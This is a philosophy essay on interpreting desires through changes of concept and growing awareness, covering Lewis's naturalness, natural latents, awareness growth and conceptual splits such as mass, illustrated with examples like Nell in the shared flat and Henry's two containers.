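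Suppose we judge simplicity by the agent's own model at the time. Vera grew up with "grue" and "bleen" and collects grue stones. Last week a friend persuaded her to think in terms of green and blue. She would still pick up the same stones as before, and she doesn't expect to live to 2100. But under her old model she wanted grue stones, and under her new one she wants green stones. Her basic desire has changed only because her idea of simplicity has.

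If we judged her whole life by her new model, and said that she wanted green stones all along, then what she wanted last year would depend on whom she met last week. If she had met a friend with some third vocabulary, we would have to say that she had always wanted something else.

Lewis thought that interpretation needs "an independent, objective distinction among properties", and he denied that properties become natural because we take an interest in them. By his standard, Vera wanted green stones both before and after she met her friend, unless something supports interpreting her as wanting grue stones. If she had left instructions for her heirs to collect blue stones from 2100 onwards, that would support the grue interpretation.

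This standard stays the same when an agent changes its mind, so a desire can't change just because the agent has come to find different things simple. But it also means that agents and interpreters can be wrong about which properties are natural. Lewis thought physicists discover the natural properties and the laws together, so the final list may include properties we don't expect. In *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, Williams (2010) finds it odd that what the ancient Romans meant should depend on how their words related to charge, charm and whatever else physics discovers, when no Roman had heard of them. He says one reply is that a theory of meaning needs no further justification if its results are right.

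Some of its results do seem right. Physicists found that whether two distant events are simultaneous depends on one's frame of reference. We say that earlier generations were talking about simultaneity and had a false belief about it, not that they were speaking truly about some other, more complicated relation. The same goes for desires. Someone who wanted the bells of two distant towns to ring at the same moment wanted them to ring simultaneously, and was wrong about what simultaneity involves.

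Lewis's view doesn't imply, though, that the householder who believed in caloric really wanted fast-moving molecules. Molecular motion is more natural than having-whatever-plays-the-part-of-heat, as Lewis argued about the melting butter, but caloric may be natural too. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (Williams 2011) notes that Lewis thought other possible worlds contain perfectly natural properties that ours lacks, so a desire for caloric isn't gerrymandered just because our world has none.

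Eligibility also matters only after we have considered fit. Before the householder had heard of molecules, she was already disposed to go on stuffing rags round the windows whichever theory of heat we convinced her of. She would have stopped on learning that there was no caloric if she had wanted it for its own sake, or on being convinced that caloric warms rooms and molecules don't if she had wanted molecular motion for its own sake. So both natural contents fit her badly, and the less natural one, a house full of whatever plays the part of heat, fits her well. (So does a desire to feel warm, if she would have accepted the drug that makes a freezing room pleasant.) Either of these desires can survive her change of theory. Her dispositions count in favour of the less natural content in the same way as Vera's instructions to her heirs would.

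Naturalness matters most when an agent's dispositions don't settle what she wants. Suppose Ruth wants fish every Friday and counts whale as fish. If she would give up whale after learning some biology, she wanted fish in the biologist's sense and was mistaken about whales. If she would carry on eating it, she wanted something broader. If she has no settled disposition either way, then by Lewis's default rule she wants fish in the biologist's sense, since that class is more natural.

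In *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness* (2006), Schwarz objects to similar verdicts about words. He imagines introducing a word, "poiu", for anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. If naturalness fixed meanings regardless of what speakers intended, the word might mean only the members of the administration, though nobody knew it. He thinks that when a word like "fish" picks out a natural class, it does so because competent speakers use it to mean the most natural class containing certain examples. On this view, the Ruth who would give up whale defers to biology, and the Ruth with no disposition either way has an indefinite desire. That seems a better account of Ruth. Lewis could answer that fit rules out the worst of these hidden meanings, because everyone who used "poiu" would apply it to 7.

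### How should we measure naturalness?

Lewis suggested that a property is less natural the longer the chain of definitions connecting it to the perfectly natural properties, which he expected physics to find. Williams proposes one way to make this exact. A property's degree of unnaturalness is the number of connectives in its shortest definition using only perfectly natural properties and a few logical words. The score of a whole interpretation is the sum of the degrees for all the properties it uses.

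In *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, Williams (2005) argues that this measure can go badly wrong. He applies it to a theory on which our words mean whatever makes our platitudes true, with naturalness deciding between the candidates. Suppose the platitudes are consistent with there being only a certain finite number of things. A standard theorem of logic then guarantees an interpretation that makes all the platitudes true and on which every name refers to a number. We can define this interpretation by listing which numbers each predicate applies to, so its definition has some fixed length, however long.

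In a world just like ours from the quarks up, the quarks might be made of smaller particles, and those of smaller ones still. Each extra layer lengthens the definition of "human" in terms of the fundamental properties, while the list of numbers stays the same length. With enough layers, the numerical interpretation becomes the more natural one. People in such a world would live as we do, but their names for one another would refer to numbers. Williams adds that, for all we know, our own world has that many layers.

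Judging by length of definition also gives a strange result for desires. Molecular motion can be defined from physics in a few steps, whereas the feeling of warmth would need an enormous definition, if it has one at all. So if both desires fitted the householder equally well, this measure would strongly favour saying that she wanted molecular motion.

However, it gives the right results for dated desires. Whatever the definition of "his neighbours are well", the definition of "his neighbours are well from 1 May onwards" will presumably include it and add something. Another layer of particles would lengthen both definitions. Williams makes this point about interpretations made by altering the ordinary one, but he warns that it may not always hold, since an altered content might have a shorter definition that nobody has noticed.

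In his 2011 paper Williams considers several replacements for the measure. One is to count some properties in biology or geology, as well as in physics, as perfectly natural. This shortens the definitions, but it changes our whole picture of the world for the sake of a theory of meaning, and it raises the question of whether belief and desire should count as perfectly natural too.

Another option is to take comparisons of naturalness as basic, so that green is more natural than grue and we needn't say by how much. But then we may be unable to compare whole interpretations. Suppose three interpretations, A, B and C, differ only about "rock", "tree" and "human". For "rock", A assigns the most natural property, then B, then C. For "tree" the order is B, C, A, and for "human" it is C, A, B. Then A beats B on two words out of three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two.

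Measuring length of definition in our own language, such as English, would distort our interpretation of other speakers. If the French used "vert" for a range of colours slightly bluer than green, this standard would pull their word towards our green. Williams also imagines beings whose surroundings have none of the features we have words for. It would be absurd to interpret their desires by how closely they match English words. Judging the householder by her new model would be the same kind of mistake, with her later self in the place of the English speaker.

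In *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, Weatherson distinguishes two notions of naturalness. One concerns resemblance and laws, and the other concerns which properties we can reasonably generalise about from a few cases. We generalise easily about colours, although they have little place in the laws of nature. Being an electron is highly natural in the first sense, but it isn't obviously reasonable to generalise about electrons unless we already know that. Weatherson argues that the second notion matters for content, because naturalness affects what people believe only by affecting what it is reasonable for them to believe. For example, we need more evidence to be justified in thinking that all emeralds are grue than that they are all green. If so, it doesn't matter how far ordinary properties are from fundamental physics, and Weatherson thinks that Lewis escapes Williams's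 objection.

This is a good account of belief, but it doesn't carry over directly to basic desires, because we don't base them on evidence. It is odd to want one's neighbours to be well only from 1 May onwards, but not because the desire lacks evidence. We would need a separate standard for which desires are reasonable. For example, we might say that a person who cares about someone's health in June but not in April should be able to point to a difference between the two months other than the date.

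Schwarz would give naturalness an even smaller role. He argues that Lewis never held the theory on which words get their meanings from platitudes plus naturalness, and only defended it for the sake of argument against Hilary Putnam. Lewis's own theory begins with speakers' mental states, and Schwarz thinks that, long before naturalness is needed, evidence and behaviour rule out interpretations on which those states are about numbers. Schwarz repeats in *Against magnetism* (2014) that there is no evidence Lewis held the theory. Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride dispute this, and Schwarz replies in *Lewis on magnetism* that their evidence doesn't convince him.

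Schwarz points out that a saucer of mud is hardly less natural than a saucer of mushroom soup. If we refuse to say that someone has a basic desire for mud, we do so because of what we know about people. He suspects that the same knowledge would exclude most gerrymandered desires. Wanting soup that turns into a kangaroo whenever nobody is looking, for example, would be even more unusual than wanting mud. Elliott agrees that naturalness was only one of several factors in Lewis's principles of humanity, and he finds the attention it has received mostly a distraction.

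They are probably right about human beings. We don't need a theory of properties to reject the reading on which the man had always cared about his neighbours' health from 1 May onwards. But our knowledge of people is no guide to Martians, who may often want things until a certain date. If we could find a satisfactory measure of naturalness, it could still give us a reason to say that a Martian's basic desires had changed, rather than that the Martian had always had one complicated desire.

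### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) study mathematically when a concept in one model must have a counterpart in another, however different the second model's internal structure is. They treat concepts as latent variables, which are quantities a model uses to explain what the agent observes. For example, if we see only the rolls of a die, its bias is a latent variable.

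They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models give the same probabilities to some pair of observations, X₁ and X₂. An agent before and after a revision could take the two parts. Each model explains the link between X₁ and X₂ by a latent variable, Λ. Two conditions are important:

- Mediation: once we know Λ, learning X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
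- Redundancy: we can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can find the temperature from any sizeable part of the gas, and once we know it, the detailed state of one part gives us no further information about the state of a distant part.

Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents agree about the observations and that both latents satisfy mediation. They prove that, under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

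To see why, suppose the householder has a thermometer by the window and another by the door. They always agree on whether the room is warm or cold, but each needle also trembles at random. Her old model explains the agreement by whether there is plenty of caloric in the room. This is a natural latent, since she can learn it from either thermometer and the needles tremble independently. Her new model explains the same readings by the motion of molecules. If the new variable left it open whether the room was warm, she could know its value and still learn something about one thermometer by reading the other, so mediation would fail. The new variable must therefore determine whether the room is warm, and she can translate her old concept into her new model.

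For the other half of the theorem, suppose that Alice's latent also included the trembling of the needle on the thermometer by the window. It would still satisfy mediation. But Bob could use the reading by the door as his latent, which also satisfies mediation, and Alice's latent would not be a function of his. Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever he chooses, only if she can read it off either thermometer. If the conditions hold with a small error, Bob's latent still nearly determines Alice's.

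These conditions improve on counting connectives because they are exact and don't refer to fundamental physics. They depend on predictions that the two models share, not on either model's idea of simplicity. The theorem therefore covers only the observations about which the old and new models agree, but people often revise a theory because it predicted the wrong thing. Many pairs of observations also have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity is fixed by each observation separately and accounts for all the dependence between them.

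The theorem also doesn't settle what anyone wants. Suppose we relabel temperatures by swapping 5 and 20 degrees. We can recover the true temperature from the scrambled one and vice versa, so if either is a natural latent, both are. A householder who wants her room at 20 degrees and one who wants it at a scrambled 20 degrees, which is a true 5, can both translate their desires perfectly into the new model. So can someone who wants the room warm until 1 May and cold afterwards. Lewis's naturalness would count against the scrambled desire and the dated one, but Wentworth and Lorell's conditions don't.

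The householder can therefore be sure that her new model can express her old desire for a warm room. It doesn't follow that this is what she wanted, or that she still wants it. If she also wanted there to be a fluid in the room, whatever the thermometers showed, the theorem doesn't guarantee that her new model can express that part of her desire.

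## Possibilities the agent had never considered

We have been trying to find out what someone wants by asking what she would do after a discovery, such as the householder's learning about molecules. This test requires that people already have dispositions towards possibilities they have never considered. Lewis makes the same assumption, since his P and U cover every possible world, including those Karl has never thought about.

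On a rival view, we have beliefs and desires only about the possibilities we represent, and a discovery adds to those possibilities. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, holds that reason doesn't require anyone to be aware of every possibility. In the published version of the book, he wrote that we can form attitudes only to propositions we are aware of. When it first occurs to you that tomorrow might be misty, your response on Lewis's view shows what you already thought of mist, while on Bradley's view you are making up your mind about it. If Bradley is right, there may be no fact about what someone wanted in a situation she had never thought of.

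### The singer in the shower and the coin

Philosophers call this kind of discovery awareness growth. Bradley's rule is to keep your old probabilities in the same proportions, so if you thought cold rain four times as likely as cold snow, you should still think so after you realize that mist is also possible. In *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, Anna Mahtani describes two cases in which this rule fails.

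A guest, whom we can call Nell, is staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord. She knows that Bob is a tenant and that there is only one landlord. One morning she hears singing from the shower, and thinks it equally likely to be the landlord or Bob. Then it occurs to her that there might be another tenant. Mahtani leaves Nell's new probabilities open, but these would be reasonable:

| Who is singing? | The landlord | Bob | Another tenant |
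|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 | 0.5 | not considered |
| After | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

At first, "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" both had a probability of 0.5, because Bob was the only tenant Nell had in mind. Now "a tenant is singing" has a probability of 0.6 and "Bob is singing" has 0.4.

In Mahtani's other case, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you think the tails side always shows a lion. Then you become aware that some ten-pence coins show Stonehenge instead.

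| How does the coin land? | Heads | Tails, with a lion | Tails, with Stonehenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 | 0.5 | not considered |
| After | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The two cases have the same structure and the same starting probabilities. "Bob" and "a tenant" covered the same possibilities until Nell thought of another tenant, just as "a lion" and "tails" did until you thought of Stonehenge. But in the flat case a tenant becomes more likely than the landlord, whereas tails doesn't become more likely than heads.

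Bradley's rule gets both cases wrong. It would keep "Bob" and "a tenant" equally probable, which leaves no probability for another tenant, and it would leave none for Stonehenge either. Mahtani also considers a weaker rule, which keeps two propositions in proportion only when the new possibility, if true, would rule out both or leave their proportions unchanged. This rule allows the right answer in the flat, where Bob and the landlord stay equally probable and "a tenant" becomes more probable than either. But it also keeps heads and the lion equally probable, so learning of a second design would make you think tails more likely than heads. Since the earlier probabilities are the same in both cases, no rule based only on those probabilities and the relations between the propositions can give the right answer in both.

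### Attitudes to what has never crossed your mind

Mahtani's explanation is that you already had attitudes to the new possibilities, although you had never consciously considered them. Suppose Nell is wondering who is singing in the shower when she turns on the kitchen tap. The shower stops running, and the singer shouts to the landlord to fix it, adding that Bob isn't the only tenant with rights. If this is Nell's first visit and the place looks like communal housing, she will be mildly surprised. If she is an old friend who knows the flat well and hears all of Bob's news, she will be astonished. She hadn't considered the possibility of another tenant in either version. Mahtani argues that if Nell had no prior attitude to that possibility, we can't explain why her surprise differs.

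That seems too quick. Nell believed that Bob told her everything, which is enough to explain her astonishment. Perhaps she had no attitude to there being another tenant and was only ready to form one from her other beliefs. This distinction matters less to Lewis than to Bradley, because Lewis interprets people partly by what they would do after evidence they never get, and Nell's readiness to be astonished is a disposition of that kind. The distinction starts to matter if she could form the attitude in more than one way.

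We also have to decide which dispositions count. Mahtani asks whether we should look at the bets someone would accept once the offer had brought the possibility to mind, or at her behaviour more generally. A traveller who has never wondered whether a bus goes to a certain town might still stop to check the timetable when she passes a bus stop, and might not be surprised to see a bus to that town go by.

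Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, argues that reason constrains our responses to new possibilities much less than our responses to new evidence. Suppose you know nothing about your friend Jan's politics, and give a probability of a third each to her being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative. You then learn that liberals divide into classical liberals and ordoliberals. You might reasonably give each of the four positions a quarter, since you would have done so if you had known the full list from the start. You might also reasonably keep the centrists and conservatives at a third each and divide the liberals' third between the two kinds. Because more than one response is reasonable, a charitable interpreter can't work out yours just by assuming that you are reasonable, and needs to know what you in particular would do.

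### Bob, or any tenant?

The same question arises about desires. Suppose Nell hoped that "the tenant" was singing, because that would mean he was in good spirits. She may have wanted Bob to be in good spirits because she likes him, or she may have wanted this for any tenant because she thinks tenants have a hard time. As long as Bob was the only tenant she had in mind, she had no reason to distinguish these desires.

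We can distinguish them by watching what she does at the tap. Running it would get her a cup of tea at once but spoil the singer's shower. Suppose the tea is worth 8 to her, and spoiling the mood of someone she cares about is worth −18. Then running the tap is worth 8 if the landlord is in the shower and −10 if Bob is. If it is another tenant, running the tap is worth −10 if she cares about any tenant and 8 if she cares only about Bob. Before she thinks of another tenant, running the tap is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (−10) = −1, so she waits. With her new probabilities, if she cares about any tenant, it is worth 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × (−10) = −2.8, and she still waits. If she cares only about Bob, it is worth 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × (−10) = 0.8, and she runs the tap.

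Her probabilities are the same whichever she cares about, so they don't tell us which she will do. Similarly, in the coin example, someone who has bet on tails will be as pleased with Stonehenge as with a lion, but someone who wants to show a child the lion will not. Yet both respond to the news with the same probabilities.

The answer depends on how Nell would have treated another tenant if she had thought of one. Often we can work this out from her basic desires. If her only reason for hoping a tenant was singing was that it would mean the landlord was still asleep, then any tenant will do, even though she has never considered the question. If she cares about people's spirits for their own sake, we have to know whose spirits she cares about, and her dispositions may not determine that.

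At breakfast, Bob might tell Nell that there is another tenant, called Priya, and that she was singing. Or he might say that he wasn't the one singing, and that it was Priya, who also rents a room. Nell learns the same facts about the flat either way. If she would then care about Priya's showers whichever way Bob put it, she had cared about tenants in general, and if she wouldn't care either way, she had cared only about Bob. But perhaps Nell would wait for Priya to finish her shower the next morning before filling the kettle if Bob introduced her as a tenant, and wouldn't wait if he introduced her as somebody other than himself. If this difference would last, and Bob's wording gave Nell no hint of what Priya was like, it is hard to see what could make it true that Nell had cared about tenants in general, or that she had cared only about Bob.

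An interpreter could still find a U that fits, because Bob words the news differently in different worlds, and U can value Priya's comfort in some of them and not in others. But this desire is as gerrymandered as a desire with a date in it. A better explanation is the familiar one that people are swayed by how they hear things. The two plain desires then fit Nell about equally well, and naturalness doesn't favour either, since neither caring for Bob nor caring for tenants is contrived. By Lewis's rule for ties, what she wanted was indeterminate between them, though it was still definite that she would rather Bob were in good spirits than the landlord.

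Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, argues that in Mahtani's cases we must work out which old propositions correspond to which new ones before we apply any rule to the probabilities. His model leaves this to the agent, who should choose in the way that disturbs her earlier reasoning as little as possible. Nell could therefore decide that by "the tenant" she meant any tenant. That would give her a definite desire from then on, but it wouldn't follow that she had it before breakfast.

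### When a possibility simply occurs to someone

So far it hasn't mattered why Nell thought of another tenant. If something in the singer's voice suggested it, she had evidence, and Mahtani points out that she could conditionalise in the usual way, provided she had always given some probability to there being another tenant. But often a possibility just occurs to us. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) gives the example of a mathematician who becomes aware of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers, and changes his methods of proof although he hasn't learned any new facts.

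Suppose Nell cares only about Bob. She first thinks of another tenant while waiting with her hand on the tap, and then fills the kettle. She learned nothing in between, so no single probability function P makes sense of both the waiting and the filling. If she thought Bob and the landlord equally likely throughout, waiting made sense only if she gave another tenant a probability of at most one in nine, and filling the kettle made sense only if she gave it at least one in nine.

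It is much better to say that Nell had overlooked something than that she suddenly cared less about Bob, though an interpreter who let U vary could give the second explanation. *Unawareness and Implicit Belief* (Elliott 2018) offers a model that suits the first explanation, because it separates what people explicitly believe from the information they could in principle get from those beliefs. We can take Lewis's P and U to describe Nell's dispositions as a whole, and add that at any moment she acts only on the possibilities she has in view. Her basic desires then stay the same when the thought strikes her, but one of them affects what she does in a new way.

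### Splitting old possibilities or adding new ones

De Canson (2024) defends Lewis's view in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, arguing that we never add possibilities, but only split the ones we had. In her example, a person who has never heard of short stories receives a wrapped book and thinks that it may be a novel or poems. De Canson argues that a rational person who has a view about novels and poems must also have one about the book's being neither. On her view, when he learns about short stories, he splits "neither" into short stories and everything else, just as he would split "poems" on learning that poems can be in verse or prose.

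Critics reply that nobody could sensibly assign a probability to "neither" without knowing what it would include. De Canson's answer, which is a good one about belief, is that we can know a lot about a possibility without being able to describe it. Someone whose friend loves experimental writing may be confident that the book is neither a novel nor poems, yet have no idea which of those two is more likely.

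Desire raises a further problem. Suppose the agent would like the book to degree 4 if it were neither a novel nor poems. He then hears of short stories, and thinks they make up a quarter of the books in that category. If D(p) is to work as before, 4 must be the weighted average of how much he would like short stories and how much he would like the rest. But 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4, and so does 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 5. He may long for short stories or be bored by them, and we can't tell which from his attitude to "neither".

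Lewis could say that the person's U already ranked the worlds in which the book is short stories. De Canson's view doesn't require this, though she notes that followers of Lewis can describe the person as grouping together worlds he can't tell apart. As with the householder and molecules, any such ranking could be his only because of how he would respond to short stories if he came across them. So even if de Canson is right, we still need the dispositions Mahtani appeals to in order to know what he wanted.

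Steele and Stefánsson hold the opposite view in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*. They describe someone deciding whether to see a film, which she thinks will be in French or German and will be a thriller or a comedy. That gives her four possibilities. If it occurs to her that the film might be a drama, she has six. If it occurs to her instead that the language might be easy or difficult, she has eight. On their model, a possibility is just a way of marking each simple proposition she is aware of as true or false, so when she becomes aware of a new proposition, she gets a new set of possibilities. "It's a thriller" is still the same proposition, but it now corresponds to a different set of possibilities.

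They argue that a person would need to grasp every possibility to make sense of "everything I haven't thought of". They concede that people may entertain such vague propositions, but deny that reason requires it. They also argue that new possibilities can overturn any of our old comparisons. If the cinema's owner is simple-minded, the thought that films can have easy or difficult language may lead her to expect easy language, and so to think for the first time that a thriller is likelier than a comedy.

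This is a better description than de Canson's of what Nell had in mind as she stood at the tap. But on their model, "a tenant is singing" and "Bob is singing" corresponded to the same possibilities before she thought of another tenant, and correspond to different ones afterwards. Both propositions are still in the model, and it doesn't determine which of them she had hoped for. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, a book on the same subject, Steele and Stefánsson take people's basic ends as given. They also count someone as aware of a possibility only if she could take it into account in her decision without further evidence or reflection. Nell could therefore be unaware of the other tenant in their sense and still have the dispositions that Mahtani describes. So the number of possibilities she represents doesn't settle whether there is a fact about what she wanted.

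### Fearing what you can't name

People also have attitudes toward possibilities they suspect they have missed. *Beyond Uncertainty* describes a conservationist who cares only about getting rid of weeds and pests, and is deciding whether to release a moth that may eat an invasive cactus. Suppose that for each possibility she can list, she prefers releasing the moth if that possibility is true, but she still decides against it. Steele and Stefánsson explain that if she is rational, we can infer that she expects releasing the moth to turn out worse than not releasing it under the possibilities she can't list.

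Then she sees a moth land on a native plant, and realises that the moth might itself become a pest. She already wanted to get rid of pests, so this outcome was bad by her standards before she thought of it. In many discoveries, an old desire is general enough to cover the new possibility. Before she saw the moth, she was afraid that something would go wrong, but we shouldn't say she was afraid that the moth would become a pest.

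Steele and Stefánsson argue that if you expect to reverse a preference merely by becoming aware of more possibilities, you should not hold that preference now. Otherwise you would be willing to pay to stop yourself acting on a fuller view of the situation. This suggests that we could interpret someone before a discovery by asking what she would prefer after it. However, they exclude discoveries that change a person's fundamental values, so we would have to know that her basic desires had stayed the same before we could use her later preferences to identify those desires.

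Discoveries that require a new concept are the hardest to interpret. Mahtani doesn't try to explain cases involving radically new concepts, or the way children learn. We can ask Nell what she would do if there were another tenant, but we can't offer the householder a bet about molecules until we teach her what they are, and the lesson may change what she wants. A competent lesson wouldn't change her desire for a warm house. But suppose she also liked to think of the house as full of something. She might feel that the house was as full as ever if a teacher told her that the air was full of particles in constant motion, but feel a loss if he told her that there was mostly empty space between them. If her reaction would depend on which fact she heard first, and would stay the same after she learned both, there was probably no fact before the lesson about whether molecules would satisfy her.

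## When the thing wanted splits in two or does not exist

Before Newton, physicists did not distinguish a thing's mass from its weight. Suppose a merchant in 1400 always wants the heavier of two sacks. Things weigh about a sixth as much on the Moon as on Earth, so a 12 kg sack on the Moon weighs about as much as a 2 kg sack on Earth. Would the merchant rather own that sack or a 10 kg sack on Earth, which has less mass but more weight?

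The philosopher Hartry Field discusses a pair like this in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, where he argues that "heavier than", as people used it before Newton, "sort of stood for" each relation and didn't definitely stand for either. No third relation fits their use of the words better. The words can't have stood for nothing, because people often said something true when they called one thing heavier than another. The merchant definitely preferred a sack that had both more mass and more weight, and almost every pair he met included one. For the pair with one sack on the Moon and the other on the Earth, there may be no fact about which he wanted.

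Field thinks that Einstein split the concept of mass in two, as Newton had done with heaviness. He first argued this in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, "mass" as Newton's followers used it partially refers to two different magnitudes.

### Two containers

One of these magnitudes is rest mass, the mass we find when a body is at rest relative to us. The other is relativistic mass, which is the body's momentum divided by its velocity and grows as the body speeds up:

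M = m ÷ √(1 − v²/c²)

Here M is the relativistic mass, m the rest mass, v the speed and c the speed of light. A 1 kg weight moving at 300 metres a second gains about half a billionth of a gram, so nobody noticed the difference for two centuries.

Henry, a rich eccentric living in 1850, wants to own as much mass as he can, for its own sake. Suppose we could offer him one of two containers. The second has a rest mass of 1 kg and is flying past him at 0.6 of the speed of light, so its relativistic mass is 1 ÷ √(1 − 0.36) = 1.25 kg.

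| Container | Rest mass | Relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| A, at rest | 1.2 kg | 1.2 kg |
| B, moving at 0.6c | 1 kg | 1.25 kg |

If Henry wants rest mass he should take A, and if he wants relativistic mass he should take B. He has no further purpose that would decide between them, though most people who want mass do. Someone who wanted flour would take whichever container held more flour, and someone who wanted to knock down a wall would take the moving one.

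Everything Henry did in 1850 fits both readings, so we have to ask what he would do if he learned about relativity. One teacher might tell him that a body's mass increases with its speed and that momentum is still mass times velocity. Another might say that a body's mass is the same at any speed and that momentum is not quite mass times velocity. The physicist Strassler notes that both definitions appear in first-year university textbooks. The teachers agree about the result of every experiment and differ only in what they call mass. If Henry would choose A whoever taught him, he wanted rest mass. But he might choose whichever container his first teacher called more massive and keep to that choice after hearing the other teacher, in which case fit would favour neither reading.

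Norton (2017), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, denies that "mass" ever had to split. He compares finding out what a word refers to with weighing a bag of 5-gram coins to find out how many it holds. If the coins weigh 51 grams, there must be ten, because there can't be ten and a fifth. Newton's and Einstein's theories give the slow-moving Moon the same mass, apart from tiny errors, and Norton thinks both theories are about the same property because there is nothing else nearby for the word to mean. This is a good reply to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who held that Newton and Einstein were talking about different things. But there are two candidates close to Newton's mass, so Henry's case is more like a bag weighing 52.5 grams, which is as close to the weight of ten coins as to that of eleven.

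*How theoretical terms effectively refer* (Rivat, 2025) proposes testing whether we can specify what a term refers to within the range where the old theory is accurate. This test doesn't separate the two magnitudes either, because Newton's theory is accurate for slow bodies, for which they are practically equal.

### Charity and naturalness

Henry believes what any educated person of his time believed about mass. Each reading makes some of those beliefs true and others false.

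| Henry's belief | If he means rest mass | If he means relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| A body's mass doesn't depend on its speed | True | False |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | False | True |
| The mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts | False | True |

Rest mass fails the last test. If two 1 kg balls fly in opposite directions at 0.6c inside a box of negligible mass, their rest masses add up to 2 kg, but the rest mass of the box with the balls inside it is 2.5 kg.

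An interpreter who wanted Henry to be right as often as possible might prefer relativistic mass, because it makes two of his three beliefs true and the alternative makes only one true. But this depends on how we count beliefs, and we could easily list more on either side. The principle of humanity doesn't help, because anyone with Henry's evidence would have held all three beliefs, whichever magnitude he had in mind.

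We might ask instead which desire is more reasonable. If Henry wants relativistic mass, how much he owns depends on how he is moving. To someone riding alongside B, B has a mass of 1 kg and A, which is rushing past, has 1.5 kg. Henry could slightly increase the mass of his whole collection by boarding a train. If he wants rest mass, he owns 2.5 kg when he counts the box and 2 kg when he counts the balls. He would probably find both results absurd.

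Naturalness gives some support to rest mass, which is the same for all observers however they are moving. *Mass Additivity and A Priori Entailment* (2015) takes Newton's word "mass" to refer to rest mass, rejects relativistic mass, as most physicists now do, and concludes that Newton was wrong to think that masses add up. If we applied Lewis's default rule in the same way, Henry would have wanted rest mass all along, and Field would be wrong.

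But relativistic mass is not contrived in the way that quadding is. It is a body's total energy in different units, and energy is central to physics. *From Mass to Energy-Momentum* (2026) argues that the theory of fields doesn't need a basic notion of mass at all. On this view energy and momentum are conserved, and rest energy divided by c² deserves the name "mass" because it does much of what mass did in mechanics. This again favours rest mass, but only because it resembles the older notion, and resemblance is a matter of degree. Lewis didn't say how to weigh a small advantage in naturalness against a small disadvantage in making the agent's beliefs true. If Henry would follow whichever teacher he heard first, it seems better to say that his desire was indeterminate than to let such a small advantage settle what he wanted.

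Some philosophers, such as Timothy Williamson, would say that Henry definitely wanted one or the other, though nobody could ever find out which. Field finds this view incredible. He contrasts the question about Henry with questions about the inside of a particular black hole, which have answers even if physics prevents us from ever finding them. An interpretationist has a further reason to deny that there is a hidden fact about Henry, since nothing could make one answer true rather than the other when the two best interpretations tie.

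Although the two readings are tied, we can't mix them. If we take Henry to want rest mass, we must also take his belief that a certain container has the most mass to be about rest mass. Otherwise he will seem to want one thing and look for another. Field describes the same pattern in an example from the philosopher Robert Brandom. A community develops the theory of complex numbers separately from us and writes "/" and "\\" for the two square roots of −1. Nothing determines which is our i, but they can't both be i, because the community holds that they are different.

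In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), Lewis took a harsher view of ties. He argued that if more than one set of things does everything a theory describes, the theory's new terms name nothing, and he thought scientists could reasonably hope to avoid such ties. If we said the same about Henry, he would have wanted nothing, although he plainly preferred 1.2 kg at rest to 1 kg at rest. Lewis's rule for ties in interpreting Karl is more suitable, since it would leave that preference definite. Elliott quotes a remark of Lewis's that explains why common sense has no answer ready for cases like Henry's. Most of them will never arise, so solving them in advance isn't worth the trouble.

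### A god who isn't there

Tobias is a fisherman who pours a cup of wine into the sea every morning to please the god who rules it. Then he stops believing in the god. Unlike Henry's desire, which had too many objects, Tobias's appears to have none.

In the same 1970 paper, Lewis held that when a theory introduces new terms, they name whatever does the things the theory describes. Nothing does what chemists once said phlogiston did, so "phlogiston" names nothing. But Lewis allowed that the terms of a slightly wrong theory might still name whatever comes closest, "if it comes near enough". He also held that an empty name has a meaning, settled by what it would name in worlds where the story is true. A child can therefore want Santa Claus to visit, and Tobias could want to please a god who doesn't exist. We can describe what happened to his desire in three ways.

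On one account, his desire to please the god keeps its old content, and he can't satisfy it. His U still ranks worlds where the god is pleased above the rest, but his P gives those worlds hardly any probability. Suppose drinking a cup of wine is worth 1 to him and pleasing the god is worth 500. If he thinks there is one chance in a thousand that pouring the wine will please a god, pouring is worth 0.5, so he drinks the wine himself. If a marvel at sea raised the chance to one in a hundred, pouring would be worth 5, and he would start pouring again.

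On another account, Tobias no longer cares what the god thinks, so he would drink his wine even if he became convinced again that the god was there. His basic desire has changed, though he may not notice, since he pours no wine on either account. We can tell the two accounts apart only by asking what he would do if he got new evidence that the god was there, which he probably never will.

On the remaining account, he always wanted something related, such as getting home safely, and poured wine because he thought it would help, so he will now listen to the weather forecast instead. If, while devout, he had believed that the god preferred drowned sailors and had sailed into storms to please the god, this account would be wrong about him.

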